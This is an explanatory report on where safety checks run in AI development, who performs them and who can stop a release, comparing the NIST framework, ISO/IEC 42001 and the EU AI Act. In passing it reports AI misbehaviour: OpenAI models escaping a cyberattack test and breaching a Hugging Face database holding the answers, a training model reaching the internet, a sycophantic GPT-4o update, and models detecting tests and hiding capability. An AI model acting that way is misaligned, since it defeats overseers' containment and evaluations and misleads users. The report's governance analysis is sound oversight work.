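# Where safety checks run in AI development, and who carries them out

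## The stages of AI development, and what a safety control is

AI developers build their systems in a sequence of stages called the pipeline. They collect data, train a model on it, test the model, put it to use and keep changing it afterwards. Problems can arise at every stage, and a safety control is a concrete mechanism or procedure that guards against one of these problems, such as a filter on the training data or a test that a model must pass before its developer can release it.

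Two texts provide a general baseline for managing AI risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, and is now revising it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes rather than for the properties of a product. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) review 24 sources on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps. They place both texts among those that define obligations but deliberately do not give a full design for enforcing them while a system runs. An organisation therefore has to decide for itself at which stage a check runs, what triggers it, who performs it and who can halt the work if the check fails.

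### From data to operation

There is no agreed list of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six, from data collection to updates after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has three: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The boundaries affect when rules apply. A rule that applies "before deployment" takes effect much earlier if deployment begins when a company's own staff start using a model than if it begins at public release. The stages also overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

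In the first stage, developers and data workers gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. The filtered data may still include private or copyrighted material, or dangerous knowledge that the model then learns. An attacker can also plant examples that skew the model's behaviour, which security researchers call data poisoning. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing machine-learning systems, requires teams to track the origin of their data so that they can spot tampering and trace a later fault to its source.

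In the main training run, or pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A fault found only at the end of the run is expensive to fix. Many of the checks at this stage cover who has access to the training environment and what the model can reach from inside it. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models on hold until it could move them into environments with stricter security. Such a hold is a gate, a point that work may not pass until it meets a stated condition.

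In post-training, developers refine the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. These rewards can favour the wrong outputs. OpenAI found in 2025, for example, that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so each new version is a natural point for a check. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are investing in tests throughout development instead of relying on a final assessment before launch.

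Before a model goes into use, developers also connect it to other parts, such as a chat interface, web access, and filters on inputs and outputs. Testing the model alone reveals little about these parts. Testers send the system harmful or misleading requests and record its answers, and in red-teaming they try to get round its safeguards. Performance in tests does not reliably predict risk in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) counts this among the major practical challenges to safety testing, because a model that can detect a test may show less capability than it has.

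A test can also do harm. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI models taking a test of cyberattack skills in July 2026 got out of the company's isolated environment. They then broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test.

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff use a model, often before any public release. It carries risks, partly because staff may use versions without the public product's safeguards, but it also lets the developer find faults while few people have access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work unattended for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from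 those failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

Release makes the system available to customers or the public. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can still withdraw the model or change its safeguards. If it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot then recall the weights, and other people can remove the safeguards more easily. The developer's own checks can therefore keep an open-weight model out of circulation only before the weights are released.

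Some problems arise only once a system is in operation. People's inputs change over time, and a model that did well on last year's inputs can fail on this year's without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues call for monitoring both the incoming data and the model's performance, and for storing earlier versions so that a team can return to them. Developers also keep changing the system, by training it further or connecting it to new databases, and each change can invalidate earlier test results. Because no stage catches every problem, many developers spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth.

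### Objective, control and evidence

A control objective states an aim but not how to meet it. A control is the measure that meets that aim. Evidence is a record that someone else can use to confirm that the control ran.

Koch and Wellbrock illustrate the difference between an objective, a control and evidence with an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The objective is that a human approves large purchases. The control is software that stops the agent when a purchase exceeds a set amount and waits for approval. The evidence is a stored record of who approved the purchase, when, and under which rule.

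Any of these can be missing while the others look sound. In one version of the scenario, the agent relies on an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that the company has not approved. The company had a list of approved suppliers and a check against it, but nobody had set the check to run when an order was sent. In another version, the agent pauses and somebody approves the order, but the log does not show who approved it or what the agent knew at the time. The purchase may have been proper, but the company cannot prove it. Koch and Wellbrock built these cases by reasoning and ran no experiment, so the cases show how controls can fail but not how often.

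### What a control has to specify

To get from an objective to a usable control, an organisation has to answer six questions:

- What does the check examine: the bare model, the whole system, or single actions?
- Where in the pipeline does it act? This is its placement.
- What event or date causes it to run? This is its trigger.
- Who or what performs it?
- What result counts as a pass?
- Who can act on a failure?

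It is easy to leave the pass condition vague, and a team that sets it after seeing the results can choose one that fits them. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from workshops with companies and public agencies, has teams set thresholds in advance for each step from prototype to full rollout. These thresholds are provisional, because only real use shows whether a system delivers what its builders expected.

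This report distinguishes three roles in a safety check. The executor performs the check and may be a person, a team or a program. The owner is responsible for making sure the check exists and works, which includes noticing when a set of test questions is out of date. Stop authority is the power to block, pause or withdraw a system based on the result. One person can hold all three roles, but larger organisations tend to divide them. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed whether safeguards were sufficient and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision. The group was therefore the executor of the review, while leadership had stop authority. If a firm names an executor and an owner but gives nobody stop authority, a failed check may produce only a report.

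The roles can also be split between companies. Casper and colleagues find that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, the firms that deploy the agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A bank that tests a chatbot built on another company's model can refuse to use the chatbot but cannot make that company retrain the model.

### Blocking and after-the-fact checks

A blocking check must finish before the action or release it covers can go ahead. It can apply to a single action, as when the purchasing agent waits for approval, or to a whole model, as with OpenAI's rule that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

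An after-the-fact check examines an action or release once it has happened. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. The check did not prevent the breach, but it gave staff a chance to limit what followed. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitoring in place. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the models left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. That margin is large, but OpenAI already knew about the incident, which made the replay an easier test than an unknown incident would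 be.

Blocking is usually the safer choice for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, but it can also stop necessary work. In a third version of the purchasing scenario, a crude rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency. After-the-fact checks let work continue and can cover a whole sequence of actions, some of which look harmless individually. Their usefulness depends on how soon somebody reads the results and whether the damage can still be reversed by then.

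### Two firms with the same objective

Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, each build a chatbot for bank customers, and both have the objective "the system is tested for safety before use". They use the same few hundred test questions and the same pass mark, but everything else about the check differs.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Just before launch | Before launch, and before each later change goes live |
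| Trigger | The launch | Any change to the model, its instructions or its documents |
| Executor | The team that built the chatbot | A separate test team |
| Stop authority | The building team | The test team |

An auditor who asked only whether each firm tests before use would pass both.

Suppose that three months after launch, each firm connects its chatbot to a new folder of documents that mistakenly contains customer records. The test includes questions that try to elicit personal data, so running it again would expose the leak. Birch reruns the test and holds the change back. Alder ran its test in the spring and has no reason to repeat it, so its customers find the leak. Alder's safety check is also weaker on launch day, because the people who interpret a borderline result want to ship, and no one outside the team can overrule them.

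Birch's checks also have gaps. Its test covers only the failures that somebody thought to write questions about. If each question stands alone, the test will miss a chatbot that answers properly at first but fails later in a conversation. Anthropic, another AI developer, raised this weakness of single-prompt tests in November 2026. If customers begin to ask about something new while Birch changes nothing, the trigger never fires, and only monitoring during operation would detect the new questions. Neither firm's check protects employees who try the chatbot before the launch test, unless "use" includes use by staff.

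Birch's arrangement also needs infrastructure that many firms lack. Jönsson and colleagues warn that building a full-scale system too early leads to inefficiency and frustration. At the lowest of their five maturity levels, teams run everything by hand and find each release painful. A small firm at that level might do better to keep Alder's test and rerun it by hand whenever the documents change.

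A developer can have several checks in place and still release a faulty change, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model already in public use. The new version flattered users excessively. Before the launch, automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that no evaluation before deployment tracked flattery, and that expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later withdrew it. Running the same tests more often would have done little to help, since none of them measured the fault, and the testers who sensed it could not block the launch. Afterwards, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company said it would treat problems with a model's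 behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

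## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave to the organisation, and why

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) names three texts as central to AI governance for organisations working across borders: the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, and the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which are voluntary. The two voluntary texts often tell the organisation to decide who checks an AI system, when, and with what power to stop it, but they rarely specify what it should decide.

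### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern sets up the necessary policies, roles and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure tests and monitors the system for the risks identified in Map. Manage covers the response to those risks, including whether to go ahead.

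The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, the organisation has mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems, but it decides how to keep that inventory.

Once an organisation has a governance structure, it may perform the NIST framework's functions in any order. NIST expects most users to start with Map after Govern, continue to Measure or Manage, and then repeat the cycle. The functions do not specify at which stage of the pipeline a test should run. A developer could apply Measure to a half-trained model or to a product that has been on sale for a year.

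The framework does contain some decision points. After Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. It should test the system before deployment and regularly during operation. If the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk.

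That last rule comes close to a gate, since it has a condition and a consequence. But NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals, so the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable. The rule also does not specify who can call the halt.

NIST also publishes a Playbook, which suggests actions for each subcategory and is much more specific than the framework. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and lets organisations borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like. The framework is nearly as flexible, since some organisations may apply only some of its subcategories. So when a company says it "uses the NIST framework", readers learn little about its checks unless the company also says which parts it uses.

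### Five NIST items in detail

Under GOVERN 2.1 of the NIST framework, the organisation documents who is responsible for mapping, measuring and managing risks, and makes this clear to its staff. It can choose anyone for these roles, so a document that assigned all safety testing to the team that built the system would satisfy the wording.

NIST's Playbook discourages that choice. It lists twelve kinds of position whose roles a policy should define, from the board to testing and procurement. It also suggests managing development and testing separately. In some organisations, testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. NIST reasons that this may counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it, and that it makes the testers' work harder to bypass.

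Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. This rules out leaving assessment solely to the people who built the system, but a colleague from another team is enough to meet the condition. Being "involved" in an assessment does not give that colleague a say in what happens next. The item also provides for consulting users, outside experts and affected communities, but only as far as the organisation's own risk tolerance makes it necessary. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests checking whether assessors have enough independence, standing and resources to do the job.

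The first draft of the NIST framework tied independence more closely to the decision on whether to proceed with a system. According to a passage that BSA, a trade association of software companies, quoted in its comments on the draft, an independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers would ideally evaluate whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. In version 1.0, the phrase about front-line developers appears in MEASURE 1.3, which covers regular assessments, and the item on whether to proceed has no such condition. BSA also asked for clear escalation paths, which are routes for taking a concern to someone more senior. GOVERN 2.1 now refers to "lines of communication", and the Playbook suggests escalation paths as an optional action.

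MEASURE 2.6 is the main item on safety evaluation. It has three parts:

- The organisation evaluates the system regularly for the safety risks it found under Map.
- Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance.
- It also shows that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge.

Of the five items, this one is the most specific about what a check should establish. It calls for a demonstration before deployment and includes a pass condition. But the organisation sets the tolerance that defines a pass, and "regularly" could mean nightly or yearly. Regular testing also need not follow changes to the system. A firm that tests every January would be testing regularly even if it replaced the model in March. NIST recognises this problem in an appendix to the framework, which notes that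 AI systems may need more maintenance, and more triggers for it, than ordinary software because data and models drift.

MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The wording, "a determination is made", does not specify who makes it. NIST's *Manage*, the matching Playbook chapter, recommends formally weighing risks against benefits but also does not specify who decides.

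Other items partly fill this gap. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The Playbook chapter on Measure suggests recording "go" and "no/go" decisions by accountable parties. A firm that adopted all of this would have a responsible executive and a written record, but its testers might still have no power to hold back a launch, like the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025.

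MANAGE 2.4 calls for the organisation to have mechanisms to override, disconnect or deactivate a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. According to the Playbook, this may be necessary when the system has reached the end of its life, its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it, the available fixes fall short of legal or other standards, or monitoring shows a danger that nobody can fix in time. NIST also suggests thresholds for deactivation, a review of root causes after each stop, and criteria for putting the system back into use.

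The Playbook's clearest reference to the authority to stop a system is a question in the Govern chapter. NIST asks whether the person who receives complaints that a system no longer meets ethical standards has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. The question appears under the topic of retiring old systems, in a list of things organisations "can document".

| NIST item | Placement | Trigger | Executor | Stop authority |
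|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1, documented roles | Open | Open | Organisation must name one | Open |
| MEASURE 1.3, independent assessors | Open | Regular, interval open | Someone other than the front-line developers | Open |
| MEASURE 2.6, safety evaluation | Before deployment, then regularly | Regular, interval open | Open | Open |
| MANAGE 1.1, whether to proceed | Before development or deployment continues, exact point open | Open | Open | Decision required, decision-maker open |
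| MANAGE 2.4, deactivation | Mainly in operation | Performance inconsistent with intended use, threshold open | Organisation must name one | Organisation must assign it |

The framework is firmer about stopping a system in use than about preventing its release. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has to assign responsibility for deactivating a system. Before release, it only has to decide whether to proceed, with executives accountable for the risk. This emphasis suits a product that its owner can switch off within minutes, but it suits open-weight models badly because their developers cannot recall them.

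### Who does what, according to the appendix

The framework's most detailed treatment of placement is in an appendix. NIST's *Appendix A* sorts the people involved in AI into groups and ties many of their tasks to phases of a system's life. Testing runs through all the phases and changes along the way:

- During design and data collection, testers examine the assumptions behind the system and its measurements.
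- During development, they validate the model.
- During deployment, they test the system in its real setting, including the user's experience and compliance with legal and ethical requirements.
- During operation, they monitor the system, track incidents and look for new behaviour.

This is a usable outline of a testing plan. Alder, the invented firm that tested its bank chatbot only at launch, would at least have monitored the chatbot afterwards if it had followed this outline.

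The appendix is less helpful for deciding who should carry out a check. Operation and monitoring, for example, may involve system operators, domain experts, designers, product developers, auditors, compliance experts, managers and researchers. A firm can use this broad list to see whom it might involve, but not to determine whose job the check is. NIST adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate a system are different from those who test and evaluate it. A caption elsewhere in the framework describes separating those who build and use models from those who verify them as best practice. An organisation can use the framework without separating these roles.

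The appendix places authority under "governance and oversight", a group made up of management, senior leadership and the board, who have legal and managerial power over the whole organisation. It does not connect that power to any particular test result, so a firm has to write its own rules for which failures go to which executive, and by when.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO sells the full text of ISO/IEC 42001, so most outsiders know it through public descriptions. NIST's crosswalk, a table that matches each item of its framework with parts of the standard, gives the titles of the standard's clauses and controls. It is based on the final draft, not the published edition. Dhiman describes the standard's overall structure and its certification. This report relies on public summaries for what individual clauses require, including in the table below. Readers who need the exact wording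 will need to buy the standard.

The standard applies to an AI management system, the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. The standard's main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. The crosswalk cites Annex B, so an entry such as B.6.2.4 corresponds to control A.6.2.4.

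Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities. Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation decides how to treat each risk it has identified and which controls it needs. Under clause 8.3, it carries out the resulting plan and checks that the plan works. The organisation lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability, where it also gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. It compares its choices with Annex A to avoid overlooking anything, but it may omit an Annex A control for a stated reason or add controls of its own.

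| Clause or control | What the organisation has to settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3, roles, responsibilities and authorities | Who holds the relevant roles | Whether any of them can stop a release |
| 6.1.3 and 8.3, AI risk treatment | Which controls it needs and whether they work | How much risk to accept, and where each control acts |
| A.3.2, AI roles and responsibilities | Who is responsible for which AI work | Whether testers are separate from builders |
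| A.6.1.3, design and development processes | Its own stages, release criteria and approvals | What these are |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Its test methods and criteria | The pass mark and the executor |
| A.6.2.5, deployment | What a system must satisfy before deployment | The requirements, and who confirms them |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | How it monitors, repairs and updates systems | Which changes trigger a new test |
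| A.10.2, allocating responsibilities | How it divides duties with suppliers, partners and customers | The division itself |

The guidance for the control on development processes covers life-cycle stages, testing, release criteria, change control and the approvals needed at various stages. It is the best example of the standard not being silent on safety checks. An organisation that follows it ends up with a written set of gates, but decides for itself who approves what. One firm may write "the safety lead approves every model change" and another "the product manager approves the launch", and both have defined an approval.

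The crosswalk helps show where the two texts differ. NIST lists the standard's internal audit programme as one match for MEASURE 1.3, on independent assessors. Internal auditors should be impartial, so the standard does contain an independence requirement, but they mainly examine whether the organisation follows its processes. Trying to make a chatbot reveal customer records is a different job, so a firm could have an impartial auditor without having an impartial tester.

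For MANAGE 2.4, on deactivation, the crosswalk lists the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on intended use, user information, technical documentation and development processes. None of their titles mentions stopping a system. The matches for MANAGE 1.1, on whether to proceed, include verification but not the control on deployment. This is weak evidence, because a title does not show everything a control contains and the crosswalk has small slips, such as listing verification twice under MANAGE 1.1. A firm could also write a shutdown rule into its monitoring procedure. Still, the crosswalk suggests that a firm cannot assume that adopting the ISO controls covers the NIST item on deactivation.

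AI agents make the open questions more pressing, because an agent may act many times between management reviews. Koch and Wellbrock point out that the ISO and NIST texts do not specify where software should check an approval threshold, how it should block unsafe tool use, or what record someone would need to replay a disputed action.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023), this is partly because the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would affect GOVERN 3, which deals with workforce diversity, but would not by itself change who runs a safety test or who can stop a release. NIST may make other changes too, and it will update the Playbook after the framework.

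NIST has been adding more specific guidance through profiles, which apply a general framework to a particular technology or sector. Dhiman reports that NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than two hundred actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A draft profile from December 2025 applies NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It too consists of recommended considerations rather than fixed requirements, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026).

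NIST's plans for incident response address more directly who acts when something goes wrong. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop with more than 400 participants, who stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react. NIST intends to publish voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their intended task during training and evaluation. These principles could cover a stage that "before deployment" rules miss, but they would be companion guidance, not part of the framework.

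For ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 edition is still the one that Dhiman uses in a comparison current to mid-2026.

### The case for leaving these choices open

NIST deliberately chose this design because it wanted a framework that was "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and could apply to any AI technology in any sector. The best argument for it is that these uses differ so much. A hospital may use AI to help diagnose patients, while a streaming company uses it to compress video, which NIST gives as an example of a system that may need no human oversight. If a general text required a human to approve every output, the streaming company would pay for a pointless check. The hospital, however, might test too little if the text set a level of testing that suited the streaming company.

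Firms also differ in size. A three-person company cannot staff separate departments for building, testing and auditing. If the framework required them, the company might abandon it, since it is voluntary, or give one person all three roles. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because it diverts scarce resources from the most serious risks.

Fixed steps also become outdated quickly. If the 2023 framework had prescribed one full safety test just before public release, firms might have built their procedures around that test. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the live internet during training, both before any public release. A framework that calls for risk management throughout a system's life can cover these dangers without a new edition, though an organisation may still fail to add the necessary check.

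A further argument is that an organisation knows its own system better than a standards committee does, including which data changes weekly, which customers are vulnerable and which faults it can reverse. This is true up to a point, but NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems, and that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot see the rest. The knowledge needed to place a check well may be split between a model's developer and the bank that deploys it. That is a reason to let them negotiate the division of work, as they do under control A.10.2, and to doubt that either firm will get it right alone.

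Some people who want more outside scrutiny also favour flexible rules on testing. In a response to NIST, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024), a think tank, argued that evaluation guidelines should focus on outcomes rather than specific technical methods. It also wanted external experts to take part in evaluations, and asked NIST to set minimum resources for auditors. Flexibility about methods does not have to extend to who performs the check, because test methods change every few months, whereas the reasons for not letting builders check their own work are old and apply in most industries.

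The variety of sectors and firm sizes is therefore a strong reason not to prescribe one answer for everybody, but a much weaker reason not to require each organisation to give its own. NIST could ask every user of the framework to write down, for each important check, which event triggers it and who can block a release when it fails. A small firm could name its founder, and a large one could name a committee. MANAGE 2.4 already works this way for deactivation, and differences in sector and firm size do not explain why MANAGE 1.1 should not.

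### What certification attests

An organisation can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for the NIST framework. According to Dhiman, accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The auditors check whether the organisation has the management system the standard requires and whether it operates that system.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has some value. A certified firm has had to identify its AI risks, assign responsibilities, choose controls and explain its choices, and an outsider has examined the result. A customer comparing a certified supplier with an uncertified one learns that the first has had its process inspected. If a fault appears later, there should be records to help trace it.

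ISO/IEC 42001 covers processes, so certification does not show that any particular model is safe. Dhiman notes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the law. Certified firms can also differ in how strict a pass mark they set for safety tests, and in whether their testers can block a release or only write reports.

The organisation also determines the scope of its management system under clause 4.3, so its certificate may not cover the division that built the product a customer is buying. A developer that updates its model every month will release about twelve versions between annual audits. The auditor can check that the firm has a procedure for those updates and look at some of the records, but does not approve each version. A customer who wants to know about the checks themselves would learn more from the scope, the statement of applicability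 and the release procedure than from the certificate alone.

### Whether a firm can conform with weak controls

Critics of this approach can object that a firm may meet every requirement and still have poor checks, but the requirements would expose some problems with Alder's original arrangement. It had one test, at launch, and involved only the builders, so it would fall short of NIST's items on independent assessors and regular evaluation. It would also be hard to defend in an ISO audit, since the firm has no plan for monitoring.

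Alder could fix this with little effort by repeating the test every spring, having a colleague from another team read the results, monitoring the chatbot's uptime and complaints, and documenting that the product manager decides on releases. It would then have defined roles, a regular evaluation, a reviewer who didn't build the chatbot, a monitoring procedure and an approval step. Three months after launch, it would still connect the chatbot to the folder with customer records without testing it, because its procedure doesn't require a test when documents change. The colleague who reads the results would still have no power to delay anything.

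Defenders of management-system standards reply that the rest of the system should expose such weaknesses. In a proper risk assessment, Alder would identify new documents as a possible source of leaked data, and would then have to choose a control for that risk and justify the choice. Internal auditors should notice if nobody reassessed the system after an important change. If a leak happened anyway, clause 10.2, on nonconformity and corrective action, would require Alder to deal with it, look for the cause and prevent a repeat. An honest investigation would probably lead Alder to retest after every change, as its rival Birch already does.

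This reply is convincing for a firm that is careless but willing to learn, but less so where the people running the process made the original mistake. At Alder, the managers who did not think of documents as a risk also oversee the risk assessment. An internal auditor who compares practice with the written procedure will find that staff tested every spring, as required, and may report no fault. An auditor can question the procedure itself, but needs enough technical knowledge to see what is missing and enough standing to press the point.

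NIST acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment at senior levels. It also left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, so the 2023 text contains no measurements of whether organisations that adopt it have fewer failures.

Corrective action usually starts after something has gone wrong. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update and then tighten its launch rules, but the developer of an open-weight model could apply the lesson only to its next release.

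## Laws, catalogues and official guidance that name a stage or a responsible party

Several laws, control catalogues and government documents specify some of what the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave to the organisation, such as the stage at which a check happens or the party responsible for it. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 bind the companies they cover. The other texts in this section are voluntary, but customers, insurers and courts may come to treat some of them as the normal standard of care.

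### The case for deciding in advance

Outsiders can check a fixed duty more easily than a flexible one. If a rule requires a new safety test whenever a chatbot's documents change, an auditor can compare the record of changes with the record of tests. The auditor cannot do this if the rule only requires "regular" testing, as the NIST framework does. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, extends this argument to public authorities, arguing that without common standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts are less certain who is liable. It proposes a hazard scale for AI with required safeguards at each level, modelled on the one the US Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities.

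Common rules also let customers compare firms. If Alder and Birch, the two invented chatbot firms, both had to disclose the dates of their last test and last change, a bank choosing between them would quickly see that Alder's test was out of date.

The strongest argument for naming a responsible party in law is that some duties fall between companies. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model. The bank may assume that the developer has tested the model for leaks of personal data, while the developer assumes that the bank will test the finished product. Participants in NIST's workshop on incident response saw a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notice of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Two firms can assign these duties by contract, but a small customer can rarely dictate terms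 to a large model developer, whereas a law can set minimum duties for both.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. A chatbot that tells bank customers about opening hours is not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if Alder used it to assess loan applicants' creditworthiness.

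Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text, requires providers to test a high-risk system at any suitable time during development, and in any event before they place it on the market or put it into service. Putting into service includes a provider's own use, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff has to test it before they rely on it. *Article 9* also requires metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider proposes the thresholds, which must suit the system's intended purpose. Software can test numerical thresholds more easily than any other part of the Act.

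| Article | Who has the duty | What the Act settles | What the firm still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, provider's obligations | Provider | One company answers for the system's conformity, documents and corrections | Which staff do the work |
| 17, quality management | Provider | Written procedures for tests before, during and after development, including their frequency, and a statement of staff responsibilities | The procedures, the frequency and the names |
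| 25, value chain | Any company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose | This company takes on the provider's duties | The terms of its agreements with suppliers |
| 26, use | Deployer | Competent people with the necessary authority oversee the system, and the deployer suspends use if it finds a serious risk | Who these people are and how they monitor |
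| 43, conformity assessment | Provider, with an outside body in some cases | Assessment before release and after any substantial modification | For most stand-alone systems, the result, because the provider assesses itself |
| 53, general-purpose models | Model provider | Documents on training and testing for the authorities, and information for firms that build on the model | Which tests to run |

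Like ISO/IEC 42001, Article 17 lets the firm decide what its procedures contain. But Article 17 also requires the firm to record how often it tests, and a regulator can ask to see that record, so a firm that tests once a year would have to justify that interval.

Under Article 25, if Alder bought a general chatbot and turned it into a credit assessor, Alder would become the provider and take on the testing duties. The original supplier would have to give Alder information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, Alder would be responsible for a system whose inner workings it might be unable to examine.

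Under Article 43, a provider may not release a high-risk system without a conformity assessment. For most stand-alone systems, the provider's own staff perform the assessment, and the Act does not require them to be separate from the people who built the system. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval. A substantial modification requires a new assessment only if the provider did not plan for the change in the original assessment and the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider that lists "new customer documents" among its planned changes may therefore add such documents without a new assessment.

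The Act is clearer about stopping a system in use. A provider that learns its system does not conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Deployers must suspend a system that presents a serious risk, and the people who oversee it must be able to interrupt it. No article gives a provider's own testers the power to hold back a release.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The tests in Article 9 are therefore a condition for selling a product and do not govern how safely a company runs its experiments. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 at a stage that the high-risk rules were not designed to cover.

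These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems. For systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Until then, a customer who wants a supplier to follow Article 9 has to require this in the contract.

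### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

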